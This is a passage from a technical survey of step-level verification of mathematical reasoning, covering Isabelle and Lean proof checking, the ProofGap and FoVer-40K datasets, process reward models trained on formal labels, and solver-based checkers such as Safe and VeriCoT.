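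In *what are the semantics of assume for isabelle isar*, Parker asks about a shorter proof with the same fault. Isabelle reports "Failed to refine any pending goal" and prints the rule it tried to use, `(A) ⟹ A`. The same proof works if the goal is "A implies A" instead of A, because the goal then contains the condition the proof assumes. Lochbihler, answering another user who got this message, says it usually appears because the claim after "show" doesn't match the goal, often due to a typo, or because the assumptions don't match those in the goal.

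Isar also has a less strict command, "presume", which lets a proof use an assumption and prove it later. If we replaced "assume" with "presume" in the example, Isabelle would accept the "show" line and then report that A still has to be proved. A step checker could use this to tell a user which assumption is still unproved, which is more helpful than only rejecting the proof.

### Combining the two checks

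Kamoi and colleagues propose checking both the individual steps and the whole solution. If every step passes but the whole solution fails, the system would label the final step "incorrect". This seems the right step to label, because a solution can legitimately assume A, for example to derive a contradiction from it. The mistake is to conclude that A holds without the assumption.

They haven't tested the proposal, and it would need some refinement. Suppose a solution contains both an arithmetic mistake and an open assumption. The step checks find the arithmetic mistake. The whole-solution check also fails, but the arithmetic mistake alone would make it fail, so the failure doesn't reveal the assumption.

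One way around this is to check the whole proof with `sorry` in place of every justification, as FoVer's format test does. Isabelle then accepts the claim after `show` without proof but still checks that it fits the goal. It would therefore accept the wrong arithmetic but reject an open assumption.

In FoVer's Isabelle half, the example about A would fail that test, so FoVer would never label its individual steps. The fault therefore can't get a wrong label there, but it can't appear in the training data either. The proposal addresses the gap in the logic half, where the Z3 solver receives each step as a separate formula, without the structure of the proof.

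Another approach is to track scope when checking each step. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) describes a language-model agent that records which statements each step may use. An assumption made for one case can't be used after that case ends, and the agent accepts a proof only if it has verified every step. Without a scope rule, it would be unsafe to accept a proof because every step passed, as the example about A shows.

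### When most of the steps are sound

Conversely, a whole proof sometimes fails even though nearly all of its steps are right. Hu and colleagues complain that one small error can make a translated proof fail, and that regenerating the proof may introduce errors into parts that were right before.

If every obligation in such a proof holds except that of step 6, the cut rule removes all the other claims and leaves Γ, P6 ⊢ G, which means the goal follows if step 6 is true. If step 6 is true but simp was too weak to prove it, the proof is missing only one lemma. If step 6 is false, the result may be worthless, because P6 may contradict Γ.

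Even a false step doesn't always damage the argument. The wallet proof with the false total never uses the 90, so it would be valid without the false line. The whole-solution check rejects the proof as written because Isabelle has to accept every line, including those the conclusion doesn't use.

Many failures have little to do with the mathematics. *MA-ProofBench* (2026) tests whether models can write complete Lean proofs in mathematical analysis, and sorts the failures by cause. The two main causes are citing library facts that don't exist or don't fit, and leaving subgoals unproved. Models also confuse the real numbers with a separate Lean type for nonnegative numbers and infinity, which the library uses for the sizes of sets. Some models that did very badly on this test could write ordinary English proofs of the same theorems, and graders judged many of those proofs fully correct.

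### ProofGap

*ProofGap* (Xie, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measures how much results on single steps differ from results on whole theorems. It turns textbook solutions into separate proof obligations, called gaps. The 3,015 exercises come from Demidovich's *Problems in Mathematical Analysis*, a standard collection, and the solutions come from a published set. Together they yield 26,116 gaps, with a median of seven per exercise and an average of 8.66.

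A model first rewrites each solution in the textbook-like language described earlier, and a program turns the result into obligations. Besides "We have P", two other phrases have their own rules:

- "It suffices to prove P" produces the obligation that the goal follows from P and what is already available. P then becomes the new goal.
- "We prove that P", followed by a proof in brackets, produces the obligations of that proof. P is then available to the rest of the solution.

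Both rules are applications of the cut rule, and the extra obligation at the end of each proof ensures that the solution reaches its goal. So if a prover can prove every gap, the theorem follows. One line can also produce several gaps. For example, a = b = c produces a = b, b = c and a = c.

One of the gaps comes from a proof about even functions, those for which f(x) = f(−x). The solution differentiates both sides of this equation to get f′(x) = −f′(−x). In this gap, the prover is given that f is differentiable and that, if f is even, f(x) = f(−x) for every x. It has to show that, if f is even, f′(x) = −f′(−x) for every x. Since "if f is even" is part of both statements, it can't be left as an open assumption.

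GPT-5.6-sol, an OpenAI model, then translated the gaps into Lean, the only proof assistant in these tests. Other models compared the translations with the source, and people decided the doubtful cases. Lean has accepted a proof of every gap, though the tested models don't see these proofs. ProofGap therefore measures how well a model can prove correct steps, but not how well it detects wrong ones. If a step checker used one of these models as its prover, every failure in the test would be a false rejection.

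Most of the gaps are too hard for simple automation. Eight standard Lean methods together proved 11.2% of them, and Lean's version of simp alone proved 1.9%. If a language model wrote "by simp" after every step, as models often do in Isar, probably few of the steps would pass in this kind of mathematics. Isabelle might do better with Sledgehammer, which has no counterpart among the eight methods.

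### Steps against theorems

Xie and colleagues gave each prover eight attempts at each gap and each whole theorem, and counted a gap or theorem as proved if Lean accepted at least one attempt. They first tested three small provers trained for Lean. Goedel-Prover-V2 did best, proving 35.39% of the gaps and 4.28% of the theorems. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved 33.27% and 3.32%, and Kimina-Prover proved 31.99% and 2.92%.

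Five large general-purpose models attempted a sample of 280 gaps and the 280 theorems those gaps came from. Each gap came from a different exercise, and the sample had equal numbers from each of seven topics and each of four ranges of proof length.

| Model | Steps proved | Theorems proved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 87.86% | 21.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.86% | 13.93% |
| Kimi-K3 | 81.07% | 8.93% |
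| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.50% | 5.00% |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.00% | 3.21% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 39.64% | 5.71% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 39.29% | 7.14% |
| Kimina-Prover | 35.71% | 4.29% |

GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 4.8 each proved 246 of the 280 steps, but GPT-5.6-sol proved 60 theorems and Claude only 39. DeepSeek-V4-Pro proved far more steps than Goedel but fewer theorems, 14 against 20. The difference in theorems is small enough to be chance, but it is still surprising that DeepSeek-V4-Pro did not prove more theorems than Goedel when it proved so many more steps.

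Results differ even more between topics than between models. On functions and limits, GPT-5.6-sol proved 38 of 40 steps and 22 of 40 theorems. On definite and indefinite integrals, it proved 36 of 40 steps but only 1 of 40 theorems.

### What seven steps would predict

A natural way to connect the two columns is to multiply the step probabilities. If the steps are independent and a model proves each with probability 0.8786, it proves all seven steps of a median exercise with probability 0.8786⁷, or about 0.40. For Goedel on the full set, the same calculation gives 0.3539⁷, or about 0.0007.

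The first figure is about two to three times the share of theorems that the two large models proved. The second is about one-sixtieth of the share that Goedel proved. Neither figure predicts how many theorems a model will prove, partly because the steps aren't independent and partly because proving the theorem is a different task.

Steps from the same exercise tend to be easy or hard together. Suppose a prover could prove every step in a third of the exercises and no steps in the others. It would prove a third of all steps, but multiplying that rate over seven steps would predict that it proves every step in only one exercise in 2,187. Exercises also vary in length, and a prover is much more likely to get through one with two steps than one with 15. Both effects make the estimate too low, which helps to explain Goedel's result but makes the shortfall of the large models more striking.

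That shortfall probably comes from the difference between the tasks. The prompt for a single step contains the claims that the textbook solution established earlier, while the prompt for the theorem contains none of the solution, so the model has to find the argument as well as write it formally. The model also gets fewer tokens in total for the theorem. Each attempt at a step or a theorem could have at most 8,192 tokens, and a seven-step exercise allowed 56 attempts at its steps but only eight at the whole theorem.

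Length alone can greatly affect whether a model finds a proof. GPT-5.6-sol proved all 70 sampled steps whose reference proofs had at most two lines, but only 42 of the 70 whose reference proofs had 16 lines or more. A proof of the whole theorem will often be longer than that.

On the other hand, a prover that starts from the theorem doesn't have to follow the textbook. In the exercises whose theorems they proved, the three small provers proved only 75% to 79% of the gaps on average. This figure should have been close to 100% if they had needed every textbook step. Presumably they found other routes, or a Lean method covered several steps at once.

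The figure of 0.40 is closer to an estimate of how often a step checker would confirm all seven steps of a correct solution if it used GPT-5.6-sol to prove each one. Even this estimate is rough, because the sample contains equal numbers of short and long steps, unlike an ordinary exercise, and because the steps of one exercise tend to pass or fail together.

These results also don't show the most that current systems can do. The two strongest models date from the first seven months of 2026, and newer ones have since replaced them. The eight attempts were separate, so the models couldn't read Lean's error messages and revise a proof that had nearly worked.

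Checking the steps separately does reveal progress that isn't visible from the theorem result alone. Among the exercises whose theorems Goedel failed to prove, it proved at least one gap in 78%, at least half of the gaps in 23%, and at least three quarters in 5%. That 5% is about 144 exercises, slightly more than the 129 whose theorems it proved.

The provers may have proved every gap in some of the failed exercises. A program could then use the cut rule to combine these proofs into a proof of the theorem, provided that the Lean versions of the gaps and the theorem fit together. Xie and colleagues don't report how many exercises meet these conditions, so it isn't clear whether these provers would do better by following a textbook solution step by step than by starting from the theorem alone.

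## Can step verdicts from Isabelle train a model to find errors in ordinary reasoning?

Every check described so far needs a formal version of the step. Most of the reasoning that language models write has no formal version, and for much of it nobody would know how to write one. Kamoi and colleagues therefore used Isabelle's verdicts to train a model to find the wrong steps in ordinary English solutions without a proof assistant.

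### Where step labels usually come from

A process reward model scores each step of a solution for correctness. Developers use such models to pick the best of several solutions, to reward good steps during training, or to abandon a line of reasoning once it goes wrong. To make one, they usually train an existing language model further on solutions with labeled steps, and most of the expense is in the labeling.

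People can label the steps. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) describes PRM800K, the best-known collection of such labels. Its creators gathered 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions to mathematical problems and kept about 800,000 of them. Labellers had to pass a screening test, but they needed to match the reference labels on only 75% of the steps. People also often disagree about steps. According to Kamoi and colleagues, the creators of ProcessBench discarded 30% of their annotated solutions because of such disagreement.

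The other common source is the sampling method described earlier, which *Math-Shepherd* (2023) introduced to label steps. It scores a step by the share of sampled continuations that reach the known answer. With eight continuations per step, labelling the nine-step wallet proof would take 72 calls to a language model, while FoVer's nine Isabelle runs require none. *Math-Shepherd* reports that labels from four continuations agreed with human labels 86% of the time on GSM8K.

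More samples wouldn't remove all of this noise. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that sampling estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from a given point, not whether the last step was right. Suppose a step is labelled "correct" if at least one of eight continuations reaches the right answer. A wrong step that 10% of continuations happen to repair would get that label 57% of the time. A right step in a problem so hard that only 10% of continuations succeed would get it just as often, so the labels can't be used to tell the two apart. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) finds that sampling overrates steps when the model corrects itself later, so the problem may get worse as models get better at noticing their own mistakes.

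Zhang and colleagues measured how much the source of the labels matters. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from different sources and tested each version on ProcessBench, where a model has to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The F1 score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones. The model scored 40.1 when trained on 860,000 solutions labelled by sampling, 46.5 when a larger language model labelled the same solutions, and 56.5 when trained on only 264,000 human-labelled samples.

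### Training on FoVer-40K

Kamoi and colleagues' dataset, FoVer-40K, has 40,000 labelled steps. Isabelle labelled 20,000 of them, one run per step, in proofs that Qwen 2.5 7B wrote for word problems from GSM8K and two collections of similar difficulty. The Z3 solver labelled the other 20,000, which come from solutions that Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B wrote for logic puzzles. The puzzles consist of formulas such as B → C, in which the letters have no meaning. Half of the labels in each group are "incorrect".

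Each training example contains a problem, the steps up to the one being judged, and the label for that step. The model has to answer with the single word "correct" or "incorrect". The probability r that it gives to "correct", compared with "incorrect", is the step's score. If y is 1 for a step labelled "correct" and 0 otherwise, the training objective for the step is to minimize

−[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)]

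For a step labelled "incorrect", this loss is 2.30 if the model scores it 0.9, but only 0.22 if the model scores it 0.2. Training therefore lowers the scores of steps that Isabelle or Z3 rejected and raises the scores of the others. It took about an hour on four graphics processors.

Kamoi and colleagues score a whole solution by its lowest-scoring step. A solution whose steps score 0.99, 0.97 and 0.30 gets 0.30, because one bad step can invalidate an argument. Using the lowest score suits labels that describe the step itself. For models trained on sampled labels, Zhang and colleagues found that the last step's score works better, since it estimates how the whole solution will turn out.

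### Finding errors in English solutions

The main test used English solutions from ProcessBench, cut off after the first error. The measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct step gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. The baselines are the same language models without the extra training, prompted to give the same one-word verdicts.

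| Model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 70.0 | 67.4 | 68.3 | 63.9 | 67.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 81.2 | 76.4 | 75.5 | 76.3 | 77.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, untrained | 75.5 | 78.2 | 76.2 | 73.6 | 75.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, trained | 86.6 | 88.0 | 84.0 | 84.5 | 85.8 |

Both models gained about ten points, and every gain in the table is statistically significant. Surprisingly, the gains on Omni-MATH, a set of competition problems, are about as large as those on GSM8K, even though all the mathematics in the training data was at grade-school level.

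An AUROC of 85.8 is still far too low for reliable verdicts on single steps. If the scores of right and wrong steps both followed normal distributions with the same spread, a cutoff halfway between the two means would catch 78% of the wrong steps and flag 22% of the right ones. If one step in ten were wrong, about 72% of the flagged steps would be right.

### Picking the best of seven solutions

Kamoi and colleagues also had each model choose among seven solutions to the same problem, and counted how often the chosen one had the right answer. The gains were much smaller. Averaged over four mathematical benchmarks, accuracy rose from 53.0% to 54.7% with Llama and from 64.8% to 66.2% with Qwen. Both average gains are significant, but Llama got slightly worse on MATH and Qwen on AIME, a set of hard competition problems.

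Some of the difference between the two tests is to be expected, because the choice of solution doesn't matter when all seven answers are right or all are wrong. The test also scores only the answers, so a model gets no credit for rejecting a solution in which two mistakes cancel, like the one for the square-root exercise. Zhang and colleagues found that such tests can reverse the order of two models. Their model trained on sampled labels was much worse at finding errors than the one trained on human labels, but it chose solutions with correct answers slightly more often, 65.9% against 64.9%. Majority voting beat both, with 66.2%. Kamoi and colleagues don't report majority voting, so it isn't clear whether their trained models choose better than a vote would.

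On tasks further from mathematics, the results depended heavily on the model. With Llama, accuracy rose from 47.8% to 55.6% on two tests of whether one sentence follows from another, and from 74.0% to 80.0% on three tasks about schedules, swapped objects and sorting words. With Qwen, accuracy stayed at 58.4% on the two sentence tests and rose by one point on the other three tasks.

These results don't show the effect of Isabelle's labels alone, because the training data also included Z3's labels. Kamoi and colleagues therefore trained Llama separately on the Isabelle half and the Z3 half of the data, then repeated the test of choosing among seven solutions on five benchmarks.

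| Training data | GSM8K | LogicNLI | HANS | Temporal | Tracking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6 | 39.2 | 69.2 | 90.4 | 90.0 | 75.3 |
| Z3 half | 86.8 | 46.0 | 75.2 | 96.8 | 92.4 | 79.4 |
| Isabelle half | 90.4 | 44.0 | 76.8 | 96.0 | 94.8 | 80.4 |
| Both | 88.4 | 41.2 | 81.2 | 97.2 | 96.0 | 80.8 |

Training on Isabelle's labels alone raises Llama's average score by 5.1 points, compared with 5.5 when Z3's labels are added, so Isabelle's step verdicts can train at least this model to find errors in ordinary reasoning. But Z3's labels alone also raise the average by 4.1 points. The combined labels did worse than Isabelle's alone on GSM8K and worse than Z3's alone on LogicNLI, a test of logical inference.

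Qwen 3 4B, a newer and stronger model despite its small size, gained very little. Its average on the same five benchmarks rose from 86.5% to 87.2%, or about nine more correct answers in 1,250, and its GSM8K score fell from 93.2% to 91.6%. Changes this small could easily be due to chance.

### Why formal training might help with English

In one published example, a problem asks when Sarah could have visited an art show. Someone saw her at the office from 11am to 2pm, but a solution concludes that she went to the show during those hours. Llama gave this step a score of 0.94 before training on FoVer-40K and 0.06 afterward, although the dataset contains nothing about schedules.

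Kamoi and colleagues attribute the transfer to the model's output format. Earlier researchers who trained models to write formal reasoning got limited benefits in English, perhaps because the models also learned to write formulas. A process reward model answers "correct" or "incorrect" whether the step is in Isar or English, so training changes its behavior less.

This explains why formal training might do little harm, but not why it helps. One possibility is that the models could already recognize many errors and mainly learned to report them in a one-word verdict. That would fit the findings that 10,000 training examples worked about as well as 40,000 and that the strongest of the three models gained least. It would also help explain the transfer, because a line like `total = 95` is barely harder to read than the English sentence it represents.

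To test whether Isabelle's verdicts cause the improvement, one could train the same models on the same steps with labels from a language model or from sampling. If the results were just as good, the verdicts wouldn't be the cause, though they might still be the cheapest way to get the improvement. Nobody has published this comparison for FoVer-40K. Kamoi and colleagues compare their models with other process reward models only on the non-mathematical tasks, so their results also don't show how Isabelle's labels compare with human labels for mathematics.

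### Too strict about rounding

Training on formal proofs can also lead a model to mark down harmless steps. One problem in MATH is to find the integer x with 3/5 < x/7 < 7/9. A solution multiplies through by 315 to get 189 < 45x < 245, then divides by 45 and writes 4.2 < x < 5.44. Llama gave the last step a score of 1.00 before this training and 0.68 after it, apparently because 245/45 is 5.444… rather than 5.44.

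In Isabelle, the equation 245/45 = 5.44 is false, and simp would reject it. A model trained on thousands of exact equations may well treat any rounding as an error. But the trained model was too strict about this step, because x is an integer. If 45x < 245, then x is at most 5, so x < 5.44 does follow, and a proof assistant could accept the inference.

A score of 0.68 still favors "correct", but it can change which solution wins. A solution's score is that of its lowest-scoring step, so a correct solution containing this step can get at most 0.68 and would lose to a wrong solution whose lowest score was 0.70. Longer solutions are more likely to be affected. If a model wrongly marks down 5% of correct steps, independently of each other, about 40% of correct ten-step solutions will contain at least one such step.

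FoVer also labels some true steps "incorrect", which could make the trained models even stricter. Kamoi and colleagues don't report how often the models are too strict.

### A mathematical bound on the transfer

Rahman and Alsharari (2026), in *VeriBound*, try to explain the transfer with a theorem. Simplified, their bound is

error on test steps ≤ error on training steps + Δ + D + 2DL + terms that shrink with more data

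Here Δ is the share of wrong labels in the training data, and L measures how sharply the model's scores can change between similar steps. D is the total variation distance between the formal training steps and the test steps. This distance is the largest difference, over all properties a step might have, in how often a property occurs in the two sets.

The main assumption is that D is small, since the bound is useful only in that case. For FoVer, D should be close to 1, its largest possible value, because nearly every step in the Isabelle half begins with a keyword such as "have" or "then have" and puts its claim in quotation marks, while almost no English step does. The bound then guarantees only that the error rate is at most about 100%, which is true of any model.

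Rahman and Alsharari calculate the bound for values of D from 0.05 to 0.30, but they don't explain how they measured D or why it would be so small. For D = 0.05, they give an error bound of 0.168 but a transfer accuracy of 78.6%, which would mean an error of 0.214. Either the two figures measure different things, which they don't explain, or the model's error exceeded the bound.

D compares only the steps, so the proof also works only if a given step has the same label in both settings. The rounding example violates this condition because Isabelle would reject an equation that a human grader accepts.

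The theorem makes it plausible that fewer label errors and greater similarity between the tasks would help, but few people would have doubted that. A more promising approach, which *VeriBound* doesn't attempt, might be to compare a model's internal representations of formal and English steps, because these can be similar even when the texts look different.

### Formal labels on English proofs

Later researchers have mostly used Lean. Before FoVer, Lu, Wan and colleagues had already used Lean's error messages to train a model that scores steps, in *Process-Driven Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2024), but they aimed to improve translation into Lean. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) rewards a model for each proof command that Lean accepts. Both papers deal with models that write formal text.

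In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) come closer to FoVer's aim and avoid most of the jump from formal text to English. They asked Claude models to prove theorems in numbered English steps and to write a Lean version of each step. The models got no feedback from Lean, so their mistakes stayed in the proofs. Lean then checked the formal steps, and each result became the label for the matching English step. The dataset has 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labelled steps, and a model trained on it reads only the English.

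The labels follow a different rule from FoVer's. Steps before the first failure count as correct, and the failed step and all later ones count as incorrect. In another call, a language model decides whether the failure was in the mathematics or only in the Lean code, and repairs simple syntax errors. The researchers kept only the incorrect proofs that this model attributed to a mathematical error.

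The researchers also checked samples of the labels, which Kamoi and colleagues didn't do. The judge, Claude Opus 5, disputed the label on only one of 52 proofs that the system had labelled correct, but it found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. Many of these doubtful failures came from the Lean code, so the researchers removed the error types where that was common. Even in the two largest remaining types, Opus 5 judged 13 of 30 flagged steps sound. A formal pass is again much more reliable than a formal fail, and filtering with a language model only partly corrects this.

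### Small trained models and large general ones

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on their data and, separately, on PRM800K, using the same method and number of updates. They also tested general models on the same task without special training. Each column below uses a different measure, so figures are comparable only within a column.

| Model | LeanPRM-Bench | Hard2Verify | ProcessBench | PRMBench | IMO-GradingBench |
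|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 48.2 | 37.1 | 74.3 | 42.5 | 53.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, human labels | 60.3 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 43.3 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, Lean labels | 74.7 | 72.8 | 74.9 | 47.4 | 66.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.7 | 83.1 | 84.9 | 48.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.3 | 81.0 | 84.5 | 47.6 | 81.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78.3 | 86.0 | 84.7 | 48.6 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.3 | 85.5 | 79.8 | 47.1 | 83.2 |

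Lean labels beat human labels on four of the five benchmarks. This is better evidence for formal labels than FoVer provides, but the two training sets contain different kinds of text. PRM800K consists of short solutions with a final answer, while the Lean data consists of proofs, like most of the benchmarks where Lean labels did better. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't train on the same proofs with labels from a language model, so they can't separate the effect of Lean's verdicts from the effect of the proofs.

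On ProcessBench, Lean labels improved the model by only 0.6 points, while human labels improved it by 8.7. This may be because Lean's labels mark the first step that lacks a justification, while ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it makes the solution invalid. At three successive points in a longer training run, the number of steps the model flagged too early rose from 158 to 236 to 379. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think this difference in strictness explains most of the gap, but they haven't checked whether the flagged steps were true.

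The general models beat the small trained one by 5 to 19 points on Hard2Verify, ProcessBench and IMO-GradingBench, and were about level with it on PRMBench. The small model also looks competitive on LeanPRM-Bench, but the labels there came from the same process as its training data. If the step labelled as the first error is actually sound in 13 of every 30 incorrect proofs in LeanPRM-Bench, a judge who labelled everything else perfectly would score about 78%. So the general models may already be near the highest score a careful judge could get on that test.

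Two proofs from that benchmark illustrate the difference. The small model here is the version trained for longer. One proof has 19 steps and stops before reaching its conclusion. The small model flagged the last step, as the labelling rule requires, while all four general models accepted every step. The other proof has a wrong coefficient in an algebraic identity, which all four general models found and the small model missed.

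A small model costs much less to run, which matters when it has to judge millions of steps. But the model trained on Lean labels was only modestly better at choosing proofs. Given 16 proofs of an Olympiad problem, it picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the model trained on human labels and 32.4% for a random choice.

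## How do Lean, logic solvers and language-model judges check steps instead?

A model trained on results from Isabelle or Lean does not need a proof assistant after training. Other methods run an external checker on each solution, as FoVer and StepProof do, but use Lean, a logic solver or another language model instead of Isabelle. These methods differ mainly in how much of each English step they translate into formal text.

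### A Lean theorem for every step

*Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses Lean to choose among several solutions to the same problem. A language model splits each solution into steps. For each step, GPT-4o either writes a Lean theorem that would establish the step or answers that no check is needed. It may give that answer for remarks and summaries but not for calculations. GPT-4o gets up to three attempts to write a theorem that Lean can parse. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a small model trained to write Lean proofs, then gets up to 16 attempts to prove it.

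In one example, a shirt costs $14.40 after a 60% discount, and the step to check is that it originally cost $36. The Lean theorem assumes that the sale price is 14.40 and that it is 0.4 times the original price, and concludes that the original price is 36. The factor 0.4 isn't in the step. GPT-4o worked it out from the question while translating the step into Lean, so it did a little of the reasoning that the theorem is supposed to check.

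Safe checks each step separately, as FoVer does. But FoVer tests the model's own justification for the step, while Safe's prover searches for any proof of it.

Each step ends in one of four states: no check needed, translation failed, proved, or not proved. A tiny neural network estimates from the sequence of states alone whether the final answer is right. Safe multiplies this estimate by the score of a process reward model, which reads the solution's text, and picks the solution with the highest product. The table shows how often the chosen answer was right on 500 MATH problems, with five solutions per problem from each of four models.

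| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o | DeepSeekMath 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single solution | 49.1 | 26.1 | 76.9 | 40.8 |
| Majority vote | 50.5 | 24.8 | 78.9 | 39.3 |
| Lean states alone | 55.1 | 33.0 | 78.9 | 48.2 |
| Math-Shepherd reward model | 58.1 | 34.7 | 79.8 | 49.7 |
| Math-Shepherd with a second reward model | 59.6 | 35.6 | 79.8 | 50.1 |
| Safe | 60.0 | 36.3 | 80.4 | 52.4 |
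| At least one of the five is right | 70.8 | 48.9 | 87.8 | 62.6 |

The sequence of states is surprisingly informative, beating the majority vote for three of the models and tying with it for GPT-4o. But an ordinary reward model does better than the states alone, and combining it with a second ordinary reward model gives much of the improvement that Safe gets from Lean. Safe leads that combination by more than one point only with DeepSeekMath.

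### 30,809 statements

Liu and colleagues also used their translator to build FormalStep, a set of Lean statements about single steps. Llama 3.1 wrote solutions to 500 MATH problems, which contained 43,652 steps in total. The translator turned 30,809 of these steps, about 71%, into valid Lean statements. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 proved 25,017 of the statements, or 81%. Its success rate was 72% on geometry and about 82% on algebra and number theory.

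The other 5,792 statements may be false, badly translated or too hard for the prover. Safe doesn't try to prove their negations, so it can't tell these cases apart. Bad translation probably explains a large part of these failures, since GPT-4o-mini judged that 19% of all the statements matched their steps poorly. The prompt asks for a theorem that "should support the step". This wording may also encourage silent correction, which FaithformBench found in every Lean translator it tested.

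Steps that Lean proved came from solutions with the right final answer 56.7% of the time, compared with 40.4% for steps whose proofs failed. This difference is useful when a program combines the states of many steps, but it is much too small to show whether a particular step is right. The comparison is also a rather unfair test of Lean, because a wrong solution usually contains many right steps. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Safe doesn't give a precise score for each step.

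The checks take a fairly large amount of computation. Each statement took an average of about one translation attempt and seven proof attempts, each a call to a language model. Liu and colleagues estimate that Safe needs four to eight times as many calls as a process reward model. With Llama 3, whose solutions are often poor, they found that it may be better to use the extra computation to generate more solutions.

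### Lean compared with Isabelle

Safe's method would also work in Isabelle. Sledgehammer could replace the trained prover, which would save most of the calls to language models. Xu and colleagues regard this automation as one of Isabelle's main advantages, because a model can state the intermediate claims and leave the details to it. They describe Lean's general-purpose automation as not yet ready or stable, but *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer* (2025) presents a similar tool for Lean.

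Isabelle also has more formal text than Lean. Xu and colleagues count about 5.4 million lines in Isabelle's standard library and the Archive of Formal Proofs, and about 1.2 million in Mathlib, Lean's main library. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of formal mathematics with language models, leaves such counts out of its comparison because they depend on the release and on what counts as a line. Isabelle's archive covers a lot of program verification and computer security, which won't help with a step about integrals, while Mathlib is almost entirely mathematics. The size of a library matters less for checking a particular step than whether it defines the concepts in that step.

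Far more models have been trained for Lean than for Isabelle. According to Xu and colleagues, only 8 of 58 recent papers on theorem proving with language models used Isabelle. *TaoBench* (2026) lists three families of Lean provers, DeepSeek-Prover, Kimina-Prover and Goedel-Prover, and more have followed. The smallest model in *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) has 4 billion parameters and proves 86.1% of the miniF2F test problems within 32 attempts. The 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proves 82.4%.

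*From Solvers to Research* points out that success rates reflect the library, the automation and the computing budget as well as the model, so comparing that 86.1% with a result in Isabelle does not show that Lean is better. Lean's provers also learned mostly from Mathlib's definitions, and *TaoBench* raises the question of how well they handle others. This matters for step checking because a solution may define its own terms.

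Xu and colleagues asked Isabelle experts, and researchers who had moved from Isabelle to Lean, why so little of this work uses Isabelle. The two main reasons were that Isar is hard for models and that Isabelle had no suitable software for running many proof sessions at once. MiniLang addresses the first problem, and Xu's team also built software to address the second. Neither reason concerns Isabelle's logic or kernel, so Lean's lead in trained models doesn't mean that it checks steps more reliably.

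### Solvers and missing premises

A logic solver such as Z3 needs neither a library nor a written proof. To test whether a claim follows from some premises, a program gives Z3 the premises and the negation of the claim, and Z3 checks whether they can all be true at once. If they can't, the claim follows. If they can, Z3 can usually supply values that make them true, which is a counterexample, whereas Isabelle has to run a separate tool to find one.

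Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, use Z3 to check reasoning about rule puzzles, tax law and biomedicine. Their system handles each step as follows:

1. A language model translates the step into a formula. If it can't, the system labels the step "untranslatable".
2. Z3 tests whether the formula contradicts what the system has accepted so far. If so, the label is "contradiction", and the system leaves the formula out of later checks.
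3. Z3 tests whether the formula follows from what the system has accepted. If so, the step passes.
4. If neither is the case, a language model proposes missing premises from the question, a source document or common sense. Z3 discards any that contradict the accepted formulas and tests the step again. If the step still doesn't follow, its label is "ungrounded".

A language model can then judge whether each added premise is acceptable.

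For example, a solution ends with the conclusion that Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, qualifies for a benefit in 2023. One step is that Charlie is at most 18. This follows from his birth year only after the model adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. A later step is that a child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies. The system finds a stronger rule in the source document, covering every child under 21 who lives with a parent, and Z3 confirms that the step follows from it.

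Isabelle takes a theorem's assumptions as given, so it can't do this tracing by itself. VeriCoT shows the reader which facts the solution relies on and where each came from. Its test for contradictions also keeps a false claim like Betty's total of 90 dollars out of later checks, as StepProof's stack does.

The labels can be less clear than they look. Feng, Weir and colleagues write that VeriCoT would find a contradiction if the step said that Charlie was at most 15. But the added premise says only that he is at most 18, and an age of 10 fits both limits. The step should be labelled ungrounded unless the model also adds a lower limit, for example that a person's age is at least the current year minus the birth year, minus one.

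A model searching for premises to support a step may also generate a false one. Z3 would accept the premise that everyone is at least three years younger than their birth year suggests, if it contradicted nothing accepted so far. It would then follow that Charlie is at most 15. Only the language model that judges the premises could reject it. In the tax-law test, that judge found 84% of the common-sense premises acceptable.

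The experiments compare VeriCoT with an adapted version of the Isabelle method that Quan and colleagues developed for explanations. Both methods used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the language model.

| Result | Rule puzzles | Tax law | Biomedicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all answers that are right | 75.8% | 80.0% | 81.4% |
| Solutions that pass VeriCoT | 45.2% | 15.2% | 25.3% |
| Right answers among those | 94.1% | 87.0% | 84.3% |
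| Solutions that pass the Isabelle method | 14.8% | 6.8% | 1.5% |
| Right answers among those | 83.3% | 92.0% | 80.0% |

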